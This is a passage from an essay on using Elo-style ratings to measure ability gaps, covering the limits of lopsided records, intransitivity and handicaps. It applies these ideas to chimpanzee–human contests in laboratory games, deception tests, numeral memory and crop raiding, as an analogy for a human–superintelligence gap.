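Running the formula backwards turns results into ratings. A player who scores a share *S* of the points against an opponent leads by 400 × log₁₀(*S*/(1 − *S*)) rating points, so scoring 64 points in 100 games gives a lead of 100, and scoring 75 gives a lead of 191. With many players, the calculation looks for ratings at which everyone's expected total equals their actual total. Chess organisations approximate this by adjusting ratings as results come in. They subtract the expected score from the actual score and multiply the difference by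 a constant. Elo used 16 or 32, according to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018). At 32, a player who beats an equal gains 16 rating points, and one who beats an opponent rated 400 points lower gains about 3.

Only differences between ratings have meaning, because adding 1,000 to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. The exact shape of the curve is also a convention. The rating regulations of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), convert scores using a table that differs slightly from the formula. The table and the formula agree closely for ordinary results (a score of 75% is worth 193 points in the table and 191 by the formula), but at 99% the table gives 677 points and the formula 798. The choice of curve matters most for very unequal opponents, which chimpanzees and people may well be.

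### Ford's condition

In 1957 Lester Ford worked out when a set of results yields finite ratings. For every way of splitting the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) distinguishes the two ways this condition can fail.

Suppose ten chimpanzees play a simple game among themselves, and ten people do the same. The results give sensible ratings within each group, but nothing links the two sets. Adding 1,000 points to every human rating, or subtracting 1,000, would fit the results equally well. Butler and Whelan call the probability of a win between players from two such groups "arbitrary". The human–superintelligence gap has the same problem now. A superintelligence's rating is undefined, rather than very high, because there is no superintelligence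 to play against.

Now suppose the two groups do meet and the people win every game. The usual method picks the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If a person has beaten a chimpanzee 20–0, a lead of 400 points would produce that record about 15% of the time, a lead of 800 about 82%, and a lead of 1,200 about 98%. The probability keeps rising as the lead grows, so the estimated lead is infinite.

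A single chimpanzee win would make the rating gap between humans and chimpanzees finite, as long as the players within each group are already linked. A record of 999–1 in favor of humans gives a gap of 1,200 points. But that figure depends heavily on one game, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 900 to about 1,840.

Rating programs often hide an infinite estimate by adding results that never happened. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a method by Conner and Grant that gives both sides of every pairing a small extra number of wins. This always produces a finite rating, but for a one-sided record the rating depends largely on the number chosen. Adding half a win to each side of a 20–0 record gives 645 points, adding a tenth of a win gives 921, and adding a hundredth gives 1,320.

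Others start from an assumption about how widely ratings spread. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by running contests between the things they design, assumes a standard deviation of 800 points before any results are in. FIDE gives each new player two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Its table lists a perfect score as worth 800 points, although the regulations describe the true figure as "necessarily indeterminate".

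Such conventions do little harm when most games are close, but when games are lopsided, people can gain points from the convention itself. FIDE used to count any rating difference above 400 points as 400. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won 11 games out of 11 against opponents rated 2250 or lower and gained about nine points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025). His rating gain was calculated as if he had an 8% chance of dropping each point, which was far too high. FIDE has since abolished the rule for players rated 2650 and above.

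### What an unbeaten record supports

An unbeaten record does support a lower bound on the stronger side's rating lead. Similarly, when no patient in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its true rate may still be above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the highest rate compatible with no cases in *n* patients, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. In a contest, a win for the weaker side takes the place of the side effect. After a 20–0 record, the weaker side's chance of winning a game could still be as high as 13.9%, so the stronger side's could be as low as 86.1%. This corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.861/0.139), or about 317 points.

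| Record | Highest plausible chance of a win for the loser | Lowest plausible lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 45.1% | 34 |
| 20–0 | 13.9% | 317 |
| 100–0 | 3.0% | 607 |
| 1,000–0 | 0.3% | 1,009 |
| 10,000–0 | 0.03% | 1,409 |

Four straight wins are too few to show, at this level of confidence, that the winner is stronger. Once the streak is long, making it ten times longer raises the lower bound on the rating gap by about 400 points, whoever the players are. For the same two players, an experimenter would report a gap of at least 317 points after 20 straight wins and at least 1,009 after 1,000. Showing a gap of 2,000 points this way would take about 300,000 straight wins.

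The calculation also assumes that the games are independent and that the chance of a win stays the same. A thousand games against one discouraged chimpanzee would be weaker evidence than the table indicates, since the chimpanzee might have lost the later games only because it had stopped trying.

### Linking through intermediate players

Two players who are too far apart for a useful match can be compared through someone in between. Suppose A beats B at odds of ten to one, and B beats C at odds of ten to one. The model multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at a hundred to one, which is a lead of 400 + 400 = 800 points. If this is right, a direct match of 20 games between A and C would end 20–0 about 82% of the time, and would then show only that the lead is at least 317 points. Going through B gives an actual estimate, because both of the shorter matches contain some wins for the weaker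 player. (Children might be able to play B's part between apes and adults.)

Each link adds statistical error. With 100 games per link, each 400-point difference is uncertain by about 120 points either way, and their sum by about 170. More games would reduce this error, but the sum also depends on the assumption that differences add up, which games between A and B or between B and C can't test, however many are played.

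The statistician I. J. Good proposed multiplying odds as a basic principle in 1955, and Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument for it by Jech. In this argument, A and C can be compared only through B. A gets a win whenever A beats B and B beats C, C gets a win whenever both results go the other way, and mixed cases are ignored. The odds of A beating C in this imaginary contest are exactly the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument defines an indirect contest, and A and C could still get quite different results when they actually meet.

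### Players who beat one another in a circle

This happened with three Go programs that Balduzzi and colleagues examined. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network, which estimates how good a position is, and the other a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen, an older kind of program. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of their games, and the policy version beat Zen in 100%, to the precision of the published table. But Zen beat the value version in 60% of their games.

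In direct play, the value version was about 70 points weaker than Zen. Someone who had seen only the first two matches would have concluded that it was far stronger, because it came out 147 points above the policy version, which came out an unknown but large distance above Zen.

Fitting ratings to all the games cannot fix this. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, including these three, and the ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches. They gave the policy version a 59% chance against the value version (it actually won 30%) and the value version a 58% chance against Zen (it won 40%). Eight programs have 28 pairwise win rates, but eight ratings contain only seven independent differences. Those seven numbers can reproduce all 28 win rates only if, for any three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating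 A add up to zero. In the extreme case of rock, paper and scissors, all three get the same rating, and so a predicted score of 50% against one another, although one of them always wins in every pairing.

Results can also fail to fit a single set of ratings even when they are transitive, meaning that the higher-ranked player in every pair wins more often. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) constructs a family of such cases. In one, A beats both B and C in 55% of games, while B beats C in 95%. A is the best player, because A beats each of the others more often than not. But if each pair plays 100 games, B wins 140 and A only 110, so the fitted ratings put B about 77 points above A. If a second player just like C joins the tournament, B's lead grows to about 145 points, although A still beats B in 55% of their games. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that anyone can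 inflate an AI program's rating in the same way, by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

How much circular results matter depends on the game and the players. Bertrand and colleagues analysed millions of games from the chess site Lichess and found transitive results among pairs who had met more than 80 times. Results in the video game StarCraft II were less transitive. The chess finding is reassuring, but the players were all strong, with ratings of at least 2200, and the site has few games between high-ranked and low-ranked players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites other work that found circular results in human chess.

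Ratings based on games against a single shared opponent can mislead. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess program that can play in a requested style, first rates programs by their scores against the engine Stockfish with its strength set to 2000. At that setting Stockfish mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes. One version of the new program got a rating of 1890, so it should have scored about 35% against a program rated 2001 and 32% against one rated 2021. It scored 57.5% and 56.1%. The top program led the next by 425 points when both were rated through Stockfish, but by only 243 when the ratings drew on all 64,746 games. Punishing Stockfish's deliberate mistakes is apparently a somewhat different skill from beating other programs.

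Some researchers respond by giving each player more than one number. Bertrand and colleagues use a strength and a "consistency", which describes how reliably a player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Balduzzi and colleagues keep the ordinary rating and add further numbers that can represent circles. With two extra numbers per program, their method picked the right favourite in all three Go matches. These methods predict better, but they no longer give a single difference between two players that could be called the size of the gap.

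Contests can also be used to rank agents without measuring the gap between them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) counts every possible task as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With a finite number of tasks, a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow makes it hard to find a reasonable voting rule that does not let one task decide everything. Such rules do exist for infinitely many tasks, and they give a transitive order, but the proof is non-constructive, and nobody can write one of these rules down and apply it. Apes and people can only ever compete at a finite number of tasks, so someone has to choose which contests count and how much.

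### Luck, draws and perfect play

The game itself, and not only the players' results, can limit how large a rating difference can be. If a coin flip decides a share *c* of the games, even a player who wins all the others can score no more than 1 − *c*/2. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) estimated from large sets of online games that poker contains about as much skill as chess would if a coin flip replaced three games out of four. In a game that worked exactly like that, no player, however skilled, could score more than 62.5% against any opponent, which corresponds to a rating lead of 89 points.

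Playing longer matches raises this limit. A player who wins 62.5% of single games will win about 99.5% of 101-game matches, and if each match counts as one contest, the lead becomes about 900 points, even though the players' skills are the same. A rating difference therefore means little unless we know what counted as one contest. The same problem arises outside games. If a zookeeper and a chimpanzee compete over a door, for example, one contest could be a single attempt to get through it or a whole week.

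Draws also limit the lead a stronger player can show. If the weaker player can draw half the games, the stronger one can score at most 75%, a lead of 191 points. In noughts and crosses, no opponent can score more than 50% against a person who always plays safely, so none can show a lead.

Perfect play also limits what ratings can measure. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studies the board game Hex on boards of up to 9 × 9 cells, for which a program that plays perfectly exists. The paper sets that program's rating at zero and rates other players relative to it. A player with far greater general ability would also be rated zero, because it could not improve on perfect play. A difference of a few points on a small board therefore means that two players are about equally good at Hex on that board, but if both are close to perfect, it does not show how they would compare on a larger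 one.

### Handicaps

When one side wins every game, playing more games only raises the lower bound on the rating gap, so giving the stronger player a handicap is more informative.

The rating model can accommodate this. Butler and Whelan describe how to rate a sports team as two competitors, one that plays at home and one that plays away. Similarly, chess player A without a rook can count as a different competitor from A at full strength. If A without the rook scores 50% against B, those two have equal ratings, and A at full strength is rated above B by the number of points A loses by giving up the rook. Games between players of A's standard, with one giving up a rook, can measure that loss. If the player without the rook scores 9%, the loss is 400 points, and so is the gap between A and B.

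A larger handicap might leave even an expert with no chance against an equally skilled opponent. The experimenter can then increase the handicap in steps, matching a player with a small handicap against one with a slightly larger handicap, and so on, so that both players in each pairing win sometimes. This satisfies Ford's condition without a third player of intermediate ability.

The method still relies on differences adding up, since it assumes that a handicap lowers a player's rating by the same amount against every opponent. A beginner may not know how to use an extra rook. Giving one up then weakens an expert less against the beginner than against another expert, and the 400 points overstate the gap. Reporting the handicap itself, for example that A and B are even when A gives up a rook, avoids the assumption. This is enough to rank A's opponents, since weaker opponents need more help.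 It does not allow comparisons between different games, because a rook and a ten-second delay have no common unit.

Some gaps are too wide for any handicap within the rules to close. A chimpanzee that does not know how chess pieces move will not checkmate a person who has only a king left. A handicap that impairs the ability being tested also changes what the contest measures. To find out how much better people are at finding hidden food, an experimenter can reasonably let the chimpanzee start closer to it or search for longer, but blindfolding the person would mostly show how much people rely on their eyes.

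## Laboratory contests with chimpanzees

Chimpanzees cannot learn chess, but they can play matching pennies, which needs only two buttons. Two players choose left or right without seeing each other's choice. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each player has to predict the other while staying unpredictable, so the game is both a contest and a test of prediction. Martin, Bhui and colleagues had chimpanzees play it at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute (*Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, 2014). The chimpanzees played only against other chimpanzees, and people only against other people, so the researchers compared how close each species came to a mathematical ideal. This comparison was the basis for an announcement by Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, that chimpanzees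 "consistently outperform humans in simple contests".

### The matching and inspection games

The six chimpanzees were three mothers and their children, and each mother played against her own child. The two players sat at touch screens in the same booth. Each pressed a circle to begin a round and then chose one of two squares. The winner got cubes of apple, and each player saw what the other had chosen. The chimpanzees could not be told what their opponents stood to earn.

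They played three versions, which differed only in the matcher's reward. A match on the left earned the same as a match on the right in the first version, three times as much in the second, and four times as much in the third, which is called the inspection game. Caltech gives the example of an employee who wants to play video games only when the boss isn't looking. The employee is the mismatcher, and the boss is the matcher.

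The ideal is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only their own. Suppose the mismatcher in the inspection game presses right with probability *q*. A matcher who presses left earns 4 units whenever the mismatcher also presses left, an average of 4(1 − *q*) per round, and one who presses right earns an average of *q*. If one of these were larger, the matcher would do best to press that side every time, and the mismatcher could then win every round by pressing the other. Equilibrium therefore requires 4(1 − *q*) = *q*, which gives *q* = 0.8. The mismatcher's reward for winning is the same on both sides, so by the same reasoning the matcher has to press each side half the time. Oddly, a change in the matcher's rewards should therefore alter the mismatcher's behaviour but not the matcher's.

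The chimpanzees played roughly at equilibrium. As matchers, they pressed right about half the time in all three versions. As mismatchers, they pressed right in 50%, 73% and 79% of rounds, compared with equilibrium rates of 50%, 75% and 80%.

Two groups of people played only the inspection game. Sixteen students in Japan had 50 practice rounds in each role and then played 200 rounds in each for one-yen coins. Twelve men from the village of Bossou in Guinea played 100 rounds face to face, placing a bottle cap upright or upside down on a table at the count of three. They earned an average of 10,000 Guinean francs, enough to buy four loaves of bread, an amount the researchers equate to about $134 for an American. Like the chimpanzees, the people did not know their opponents' rewards at the start. Their choice rates differed from the equilibrium by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared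 with 2.0 for the chimpanzees.

Some of the deviation is due to chance. A fair coin tossed 200 times misses 50% by 2.8 points on average, so the chimpanzees came about as close as a player using a randomising device would over that many rounds. The people's deviation is much too large to be chance. The chimpanzees also played far more rounds than the people, but the difference remained when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 rounds.

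### What the deviations are worth

In the version with equal rewards, an opponent who notices that a player presses right 52% of the time can always play the best reply to right and win 52% of rounds, a lead of about 14 Elo points. Against a player who presses one side 63.5% of the time, the same strategy gives a lead of about 96 points. At worst, a bias as large as the people's therefore puts a player 82 points further behind than one as large as the chimpanzees'. This is a modest difference, about enough to score 62% instead of 50%.

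It is also the most that a perfect exploiter could win. Suppose a chimpanzee with a 52% bias plays a person with a 63.5% bias, and neither adjusts to the other. If both prefer the same side, their choices match in 0.52 × 0.635 + 0.48 × 0.365, or 50.5%, of rounds. The matcher then leads by about 4 points, whether it is the chimpanzee or the person. To gain more, one of them has to notice the other's bias and act on it, which means leaving the equilibrium and becoming predictable too.

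The deviations came from the inspection game, however, where winning more rounds does not always earn more food. In equilibrium, the mismatcher presses right 80% of the time. A matcher who cared only about winning rounds could always press right and win 80% of them, for an Elo lead of 241 points, but would earn no more food than by always pressing left and winning 20%. If the mismatcher pressed right only 66.5% of the time, a deviation of the size found in people, a matcher who always pressed left would earn two-thirds more than in equilibrium while winning only about a third of the rounds. This matcher would have a much lower Elo rating, based on rounds won, than the opponent whose mistake it was exploiting.

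Staying close to equilibrium is also weak evidence of a player's intelligence. In the equal-rewards game, if a player chooses by tossing a fair coin before every round, the two players' choices match with probability one half, whatever the opponent does. A chimpanzee, a grandmaster and a superintelligence would all score 50% against this player, as long as they could not see the coin or tamper with it, so the most that superior ability can achieve in this game against a careful opponent is a tie. The coin-tossing player also never exploits an opponent's mistakes, and scores only 50% even against someone who presses right every time.

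### Sequences and predictability

A player can choose each side half the time and still be predictable. One who alternates strictly between left and right loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. A player who switches sides after 60% of rounds still chooses each side half the time overall, but an opponent who bets on a switch each time leads by 70 points.

Martin and colleagues studied the sequence of choices by fitting a learning model to each player. The modelled player keeps a running estimate of how often the opponent presses right. After each round, the estimate moves a fraction of the way towards the opponent's latest choice, and that fraction is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, for example, an estimate of 50% rises to 60% after the opponent presses right and falls to 40% after the opponent presses left. The player then tends to choose the side with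 the higher expected reward, with some fixed preference for right that may differ between the two roles.

The chimpanzees had higher learning rates than the people (p = .040), and the model predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than the people's. (The paper reports p = .013 for this second difference in its results and p < .001 in its discussion.) The researchers infer that chimpanzees get closer to equilibrium because they respond more strongly to their opponents and to the rewards.

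But the chimpanzees, supposedly the better players, were also the more predictable ones, which is awkward in a game where each player tries not to be predicted. Some of this predictability is harmless because it is part of equilibrium play. At equilibrium, a mismatcher presses right 80% of the time, and a forecaster who knows this gains 0.28 bits per forecast. Equilibrium choices don't depend on the opponent's recent choices, however, and a player whose choices do can be exploited. If a mother, playing as matcher, leans towards whatever her child has lately chosen, the child could press left a few times and then profit by pressing right. To find out how much the chimpanzees could lose this way, an experimenter could have them play against a computer program that uses the fitted model to choose its moves.

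The comparison of learning rates also leaves out the quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions in which an animal had an extreme bias to one side of the screen. Chimpanzees were easiest to beat in these sessions. Overall frequencies can hide the bias, since a session of nearly all lefts and another of nearly all rights average out to about 50%. If a quarter of a player's sessions were completely one-sided and the rest perfectly random, an opponent who recognised the one-sided sessions and their direction would win 62.5% of rounds and lead by 89 points, about the same lead as against a person with the average human deviation. The actual biases may have been weaker, but overall frequencies 2.0 points from equilibrium are compatible with a good deal of exploitable play.

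### Why people were further from equilibrium

The two species did not play under the same conditions. The chimpanzees were relatives who knew each other very well, routinely did laboratory tasks, and worked for food. Martin and colleagues reply that kinship should make play less competitive and so move it away from equilibrium. According to Caltech, the men in Bossou also knew each other well and could see each other, yet did no better than the students. Motivation does not explain much either, because the students played for almost nothing and the men for about a day's earnings, with similar results. Earlier experiments on people, some for higher stakes, had found deviations from equilibrium of about the same size.

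These replies are reasonable, but practice remains a problem. Limiting the comparison to the first 400 rounds corrects for experience with the inspection game, but not for the chimpanzees' years of touch-screen experiments or for the other two versions of the game, which they had apparently played first. The researchers call their conclusion that chimpanzees match or outperform people at this kind of competition "tentative".

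The thesis *Game Theory Metrics of Human Choice Behavior* offers a rival explanation. In its experiment, people again deviated from equilibrium in the inspection game. They often failed to randomise, and tended to change sides after a win and stay after a loss. This fits the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that a random process will balance itself out, so that a side that has just won seems less likely to win again. The thesis argues that people make this mistake because they reason abstractly about patterns and strategies, and that their failure is therefore a sign of higher ability.

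That explanation of the habit may be right, but an opponent can still exploit the habit. A player who follows the rule in 60% of rounds concedes the same 70 points as one who switches too often, whether the cause is sophisticated reasoning or no reasoning at all. Here the contest measure differs from the ordinary idea of intelligence, and anyone who uses contests to define the ape–human gap has to accept the result.

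Because no chimpanzee played against a person, the results fail Ford's condition and cannot yield a rating difference between the species. This would be easy to fix, because a person could use one of the two touch screens to play a chimpanzee, and neither would need an explanation.

### Hiding from a person

Chimpanzees have competed directly with people in experiments on deception. In *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006) tested eight chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo against a man in a transparent booth. He had a dish of banana on either side and could slide each one out of reach. At first he let the chimpanzees have the food, and then he began to pull it away whenever they came for it. Seven of the eight mostly stopped trying after an average of 13 trials. The other, Truddy, was still approaching after 36 trials.

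In the test, one side was always harder for the man to see. In some trials he faced away from that side. In others, his face pointed at one dish and his chest at the other, or an opaque barrier stood on one side and a transparent one on the other. In the most demanding arrangement, one side had a solid barrier and the other had a barrier of the same total area split in two, which left the chimpanzee visible as it reached for the food.

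Averaged over the six conditions with the man present, the chimpanzees took the hidden route in about 76% of their approaches. They tended to do so from their first attempts and showed no sign of having learned it during the test. In about 15% of trials in the arrangements where a detour could help, they first walked away from the food and then came back by a route the man could not see. They never did this when he had left the room.

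If each approach counts as a forecast of which side the man would fail to see, 76% corresponds to about 0.2 bits, more than apes scored in any of the looking and helping experiments. Individual results varied a lot. Reit, a female, hid in 87.5% of her approaches, which corresponds to 0.46 bits. Robert, an adult male, hid in 52.5%, no better than chance. He hid at the start of each session but then began begging or displaying in full view of the man, much as wild males do when another chimpanzee has meat.

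The chimpanzees hid in 76% of approaches, but they did not necessarily win 76% of contests, because the man was following a script. In three of the six conditions, he left the food in place if the chimpanzee took the hidden route and removed it if the chimpanzee took the visible one. In the other three, he removed the food whichever route the chimpanzee took. Hare and colleagues designed the script so that the chimpanzees would win often enough to stay interested, while the unrewarded trials would show whether they hid without being taught to.

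On average, a chimpanzee approached 21.6 times in the conditions where it could get food and hid on 79% of those occasions, so it got about 17 pieces. It approached another 17.5 times in the conditions where it could not. It therefore succeeded in 17 of 39 approaches, or 44%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about −42. If the script had rewarded hiding every time, the same behaviour would have succeeded in about 73% of approaches, a lead of about 173. If the man had played to win, he could have removed the food every time, as he did in half the conditions, and the chimpanzees would have got nothing, a lead of minus infinity. The experiment is quite a good measure of how well chimpanzees foresee what a person can see, but the researchers had decided beforehand when a chimpanzee could win.

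Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, used a similar contest. A woman in a booth could again pull back either of two pieces of food. The chimpanzees could approach the booth unseen, but then had to reach through one of two tunnels. When one tunnel was clear and the other opaque, they preferred the opaque one. When both tunnels were clear and the woman was looking away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when opened, they preferred the silent one. This suggests they weren't relying only on a rule about barriers or faces. The experiment shows again that chimpanzees can choose the better of two routes against someone who reacts in a fixed way.

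In an older experiment, from 1979, people depended on chimpanzees to find food. Guy Woodruff and David Premack trained four chimpanzees to show people where it was hidden. One person shared the food on finding it, while another, who wore a mask, kept it. According to Hare and colleagues, only two of the four learned to stop showing the masked person the right place, and those two needed dozens of trials. They may have learned only that they got no food when they pointed in front of a mask.

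A win rate for this contest would depend on which trials were counted. All four chimpanzees helped the masked person in the early trials, but two had stopped by the late ones, although his strategy had not changed. If he had been free to take off the mask, a chimpanzee that had learned only to distrust masks would presumably have gone back to showing him the food. In real conflicts, the stronger side can change its methods once the weaker side adapts, but the scripts in all these experiments ruled that out.

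### Ayumu and the numerals

The best-known case of a chimpanzee outdoing people comes from the same institute in Kyoto. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the "masking task", white squares covered the remaining numerals as soon as the chimpanzee touched the first, so it had to remember where they were. In the "limited-hold task", five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before squares covered them all. The shortest of these is hardly long enough to move one's eyes. Touching the five squares at random would give the right order once in 120 tries.

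A young male called Ayumu was right in about 80% of trials, however briefly the numerals appeared. Nine university students and Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse as the time got shorter, and Ai scored below the students' average. When the numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, the accuracy of Ai and the students was between 20% and 40%, according to Roberts and Quillinan's *The Chimp Challenge*. A British television programme later set Ayumu against the memory champion Ben Pridmore. Ayumu scored almost 90% and Pridmore 33%, according to Truthdig's *Chimp Defeats Human Memory Champ*.

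But Ayumu had practiced such tasks for years, and his results come from 500 trials, compared with 50 for each student. People improve a great deal with practice. Two volunteers who went through the same training as Ayumu scored 93% and 97% on the hardest version of the task, where he had scored 79%.

One can turn this ordinary test into an imaginary contest by giving both players the same trial. A player wins when they are right and the other is wrong, and all other trials are ignored. If Ayumu is right with probability 0.8 and a student with probability 0.3, Ayumu's odds of winning are (0.8 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.2), or about nine to one.

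| Human side, numerals shown for about a fifth of a second | Human accuracy | Ayumu's accuracy | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with one session | about 30% | about 80% | Ayumu, about 390 |
| Ben Pridmore | 33% | almost 90% | Ayumu, about 500 |
| First trained volunteer | 93% | 79% | Human, about 220 |
| Second trained volunteer | 97% | 79% | Human, about 370 |

Practice alone changed the result by 600 points or more and reversed its sign. The result also depends on which chimpanzee plays. Ayumu was the best of the six, and the average student would have beaten Ai.

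With more numerals, the chimpanzee still seems to be ahead. Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online, and about 170 people played it. On five numerals, 66 of them came within 5% of Ayumu's performance. But Roberts and Quillinan had picked out the players who were right more than 75% of the time, and the numerals always ran from 1 upwards without gaps, which makes the task easier. On nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3%, and the best player managed 18%. Ayumu's accuracy did not depend on the viewing time with up to eight numerals.

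In *Primate Memory* (2021), Matsuzawa maintains that nobody, even after long practice, has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on nine numerals in the masking task. In a later Kyoto experiment, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) taught the chimpanzees two-digit numerals and compared them with six people, but they tested the people only with numerals that stayed visible, so the results don't settle the matter. Practised people equal or beat Ayumu on five masked numerals. He still leads on nine, although nobody seems to have given people anything like his years of training on the nine-numeral masking task.

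Matsuzawa attributes the lead to an evolutionary trade-off. The common ancestor of chimpanzees and people may have had a memory like Ayumu's, which people lost as they acquired language. Martin and colleagues apply the same idea to the inspection game, where remembering an opponent's recent choices would help. If it is correct, no single quantity separates the species, because people would be behind in some abilities as a result of being ahead in others. There is little direct evidence for the trade-off. In one version of the idea, people do badly because they cannot help attaching meanings to the numerals. Roberts and Quillinan tested this with colours, arrows and arbitrary symbols, but people did worse with these than with numerals.

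Ayumu's result also does not extend to working memory in general, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker review the evidence and estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items, against about seven for people. In another experiment, chimpanzees searching boxes for food had to remember which ones they had already opened. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young animal more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. Depending on the task, researchers have placed chimpanzees far below people, close to them, or above them in what is nominally the same ability.

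### How the task decides the sign

A researcher could easily assemble a set of tasks on which apes outperform humans, using brief displays, two buttons and no talking, or a set on which humans outperform apes by an enormous margin. A fair sample of all tasks would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to draw one because there is no list of all tasks.

In the tasks on which chimpanzees do well, each round is over within seconds, and the experimenter has taken away most of what people would normally use. No one could write things down, ask for advice or build something. Martin and colleagues point out that their human players could not speak to each other, and they expect people to do better than other species in games that reward coordination. In the inspection game, a person who thought for an hour could do no better than one who chose by rolling dice.

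The time limit is the clearest example of a condition that affects the result. Matsuzawa notes that people can typically complete the nine-numeral masking task if they study the screen for 10 to 20 seconds before touching the first numeral. Ayumu, at the age of five and a half, took about 0.67 seconds and was right more than 80% of the time. An ordinary person therefore needs roughly 15 to 30 times as long as Ayumu. With the same numerals, screen and players, the chimpanzee wins if the limit is one second, but the two are about level or the person is ahead if it is a minute.

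## Contests on farms, in forests and in zoos

In parts of equatorial Africa, chimpanzees and people compete for crops such as maize, use the same paths and sometimes injure each other. These conflicts have no time limit, and either side can change its methods at any time. They are much closer than a touch-screen game to the kind of power that people fear a superintelligence would have over them. But they are harder to score, because field researchers record the encounters that took place and seldom those that one side prevented.

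### Raids on crops

Chimpanzees that raid a field want to eat and get back to the forest unhurt, while the farmer wants to keep the harvest. If getting away with food counts as winning, chimpanzees win often. *Chimpanzees Share Forbidden Fruit* (Hockings, Humle and colleagues, 2007) reports 786 raids in 12 months by a community of at most 22 animals at Bossou, the village in Guinea whose men played the inspection game. The count excludes fruit from abandoned orchards, which nobody guards. Adult males were the most likely to raid when people were nearby, although it seemed to make them nervous. They scratched themselves roughly, a sign of anxiety, more than four times as often when feeding on crops as when feeding on wild food.

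This count includes the chimpanzees' wins but not their losses, such as when a chimpanzee saw a farmer and turned back, so it cannot give a win rate.

Krief, Cibot and colleagues (2014), in *Wild Chimpanzees on the Edge*, came closer to recording a contest. They watched a maize field at Sebitoli, on the edge of Kibale National Park in Uganda, which local people guarded day and night from a hut. The wildlife authority had dug a trench two metres wide and two metres deep to keep elephants out, but a fallen tree lay across it, 35 metres from the hut. The researchers pointed a motion-triggered camera at the tree and recorded 14 raids by chimpanzees in 20 days. The average visit lasted 40 minutes, and 41% of the clips of chimpanzees were filmed after sunset.

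Dogs chased the chimpanzees in three of the 120 clips, and a guard ran after them in one. If each chase happened in a different raid and counts as a win for the farmer, the chimpanzees won 10 of the 14 raids, which is equivalent to a lead of about 160 Elo points. But the camera could not film inside the field, and it recorded nothing when guards kept the chimpanzees away. Some chimpanzees may also have eaten as much as they wanted before the dogs arrived.

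The farmer may care more about the whole season than about single raids, and could lose most of the raids and still keep most of the maize. Krief and colleagues put the energy in an ear of maize at 86 kilocalories and the highest estimate of a Kibale chimpanzee's daily intake at about 3,300. If eight chimpanzees had eaten a full day's food on every raid, they would have taken about 4,300 ears. Even if the field had only two plants per square metre and one ear per plant, that would be about 12% of the crop, not counting what they trampled.

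The raids also surprised Krief and colleagues, who had expected few of them, by small parties made up mainly of adult males. The parties averaged about eight chimpanzees, compared with three when the same community fed in the forest, and included mothers with clinging infants and chimpanzees with missing feet. All the night raids happened on darker nights, although the researchers had expected them to be most likely under a bright moon.

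A longer survey of the same community confirmed the night raids. Lacroux, Robira and colleagues (2022), in *Between forest and croplands*, ran cameras for 15 months and found that 41.8% of the chimpanzee clips from the edges of maize fields were recorded at night, compared with 3.3% from inside the forest. Farmers there usually patrol no more than once or twice a night, mainly to look for elephants. Most of the night clips followed hot days, so the chimpanzees may partly have been avoiding the heat, but heat alone would not explain such a large difference between field and forest. They seem to have learned to predict when people are least watchful, though a chimpanzee could do this just by remembering when dogs had chased it.

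### Snares

A snare is a wire noose tied to an anchor, often a bent sapling that springs back and tightens the noose when an animal disturbs it. *Snaring and wildlife wastage in Africa* explains that snares do not select between species of similar size. Villagers at Bossou set them for cane rats, and hunters in Uganda's Budongo Forest set them for small antelopes and bush pigs. The hunters are therefore not trying to outwit chimpanzees, and are usually elsewhere when a chimpanzee puts its hand in a noose.

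*Deactivation of snares by wild chimpanzees*, by Ohashi and Matsuzawa, describes six attempts by male chimpanzees at Bossou to disable snares, two of them successful. The males mostly gripped the sapling and shook it until the trap broke, and they never touched the wire loop, according to *Wild Chimps Dismantle the Traps Set for Them and Other Animals* (2010). Two successes in six attempts would put the chimpanzees 120 Elo points behind the snare. But no chimpanzee was hurt, so if avoiding injury counts as a win, their record is 6–0. The same method that gave a lower bound for a 20–0 record then puts them at least 75 points ahead.

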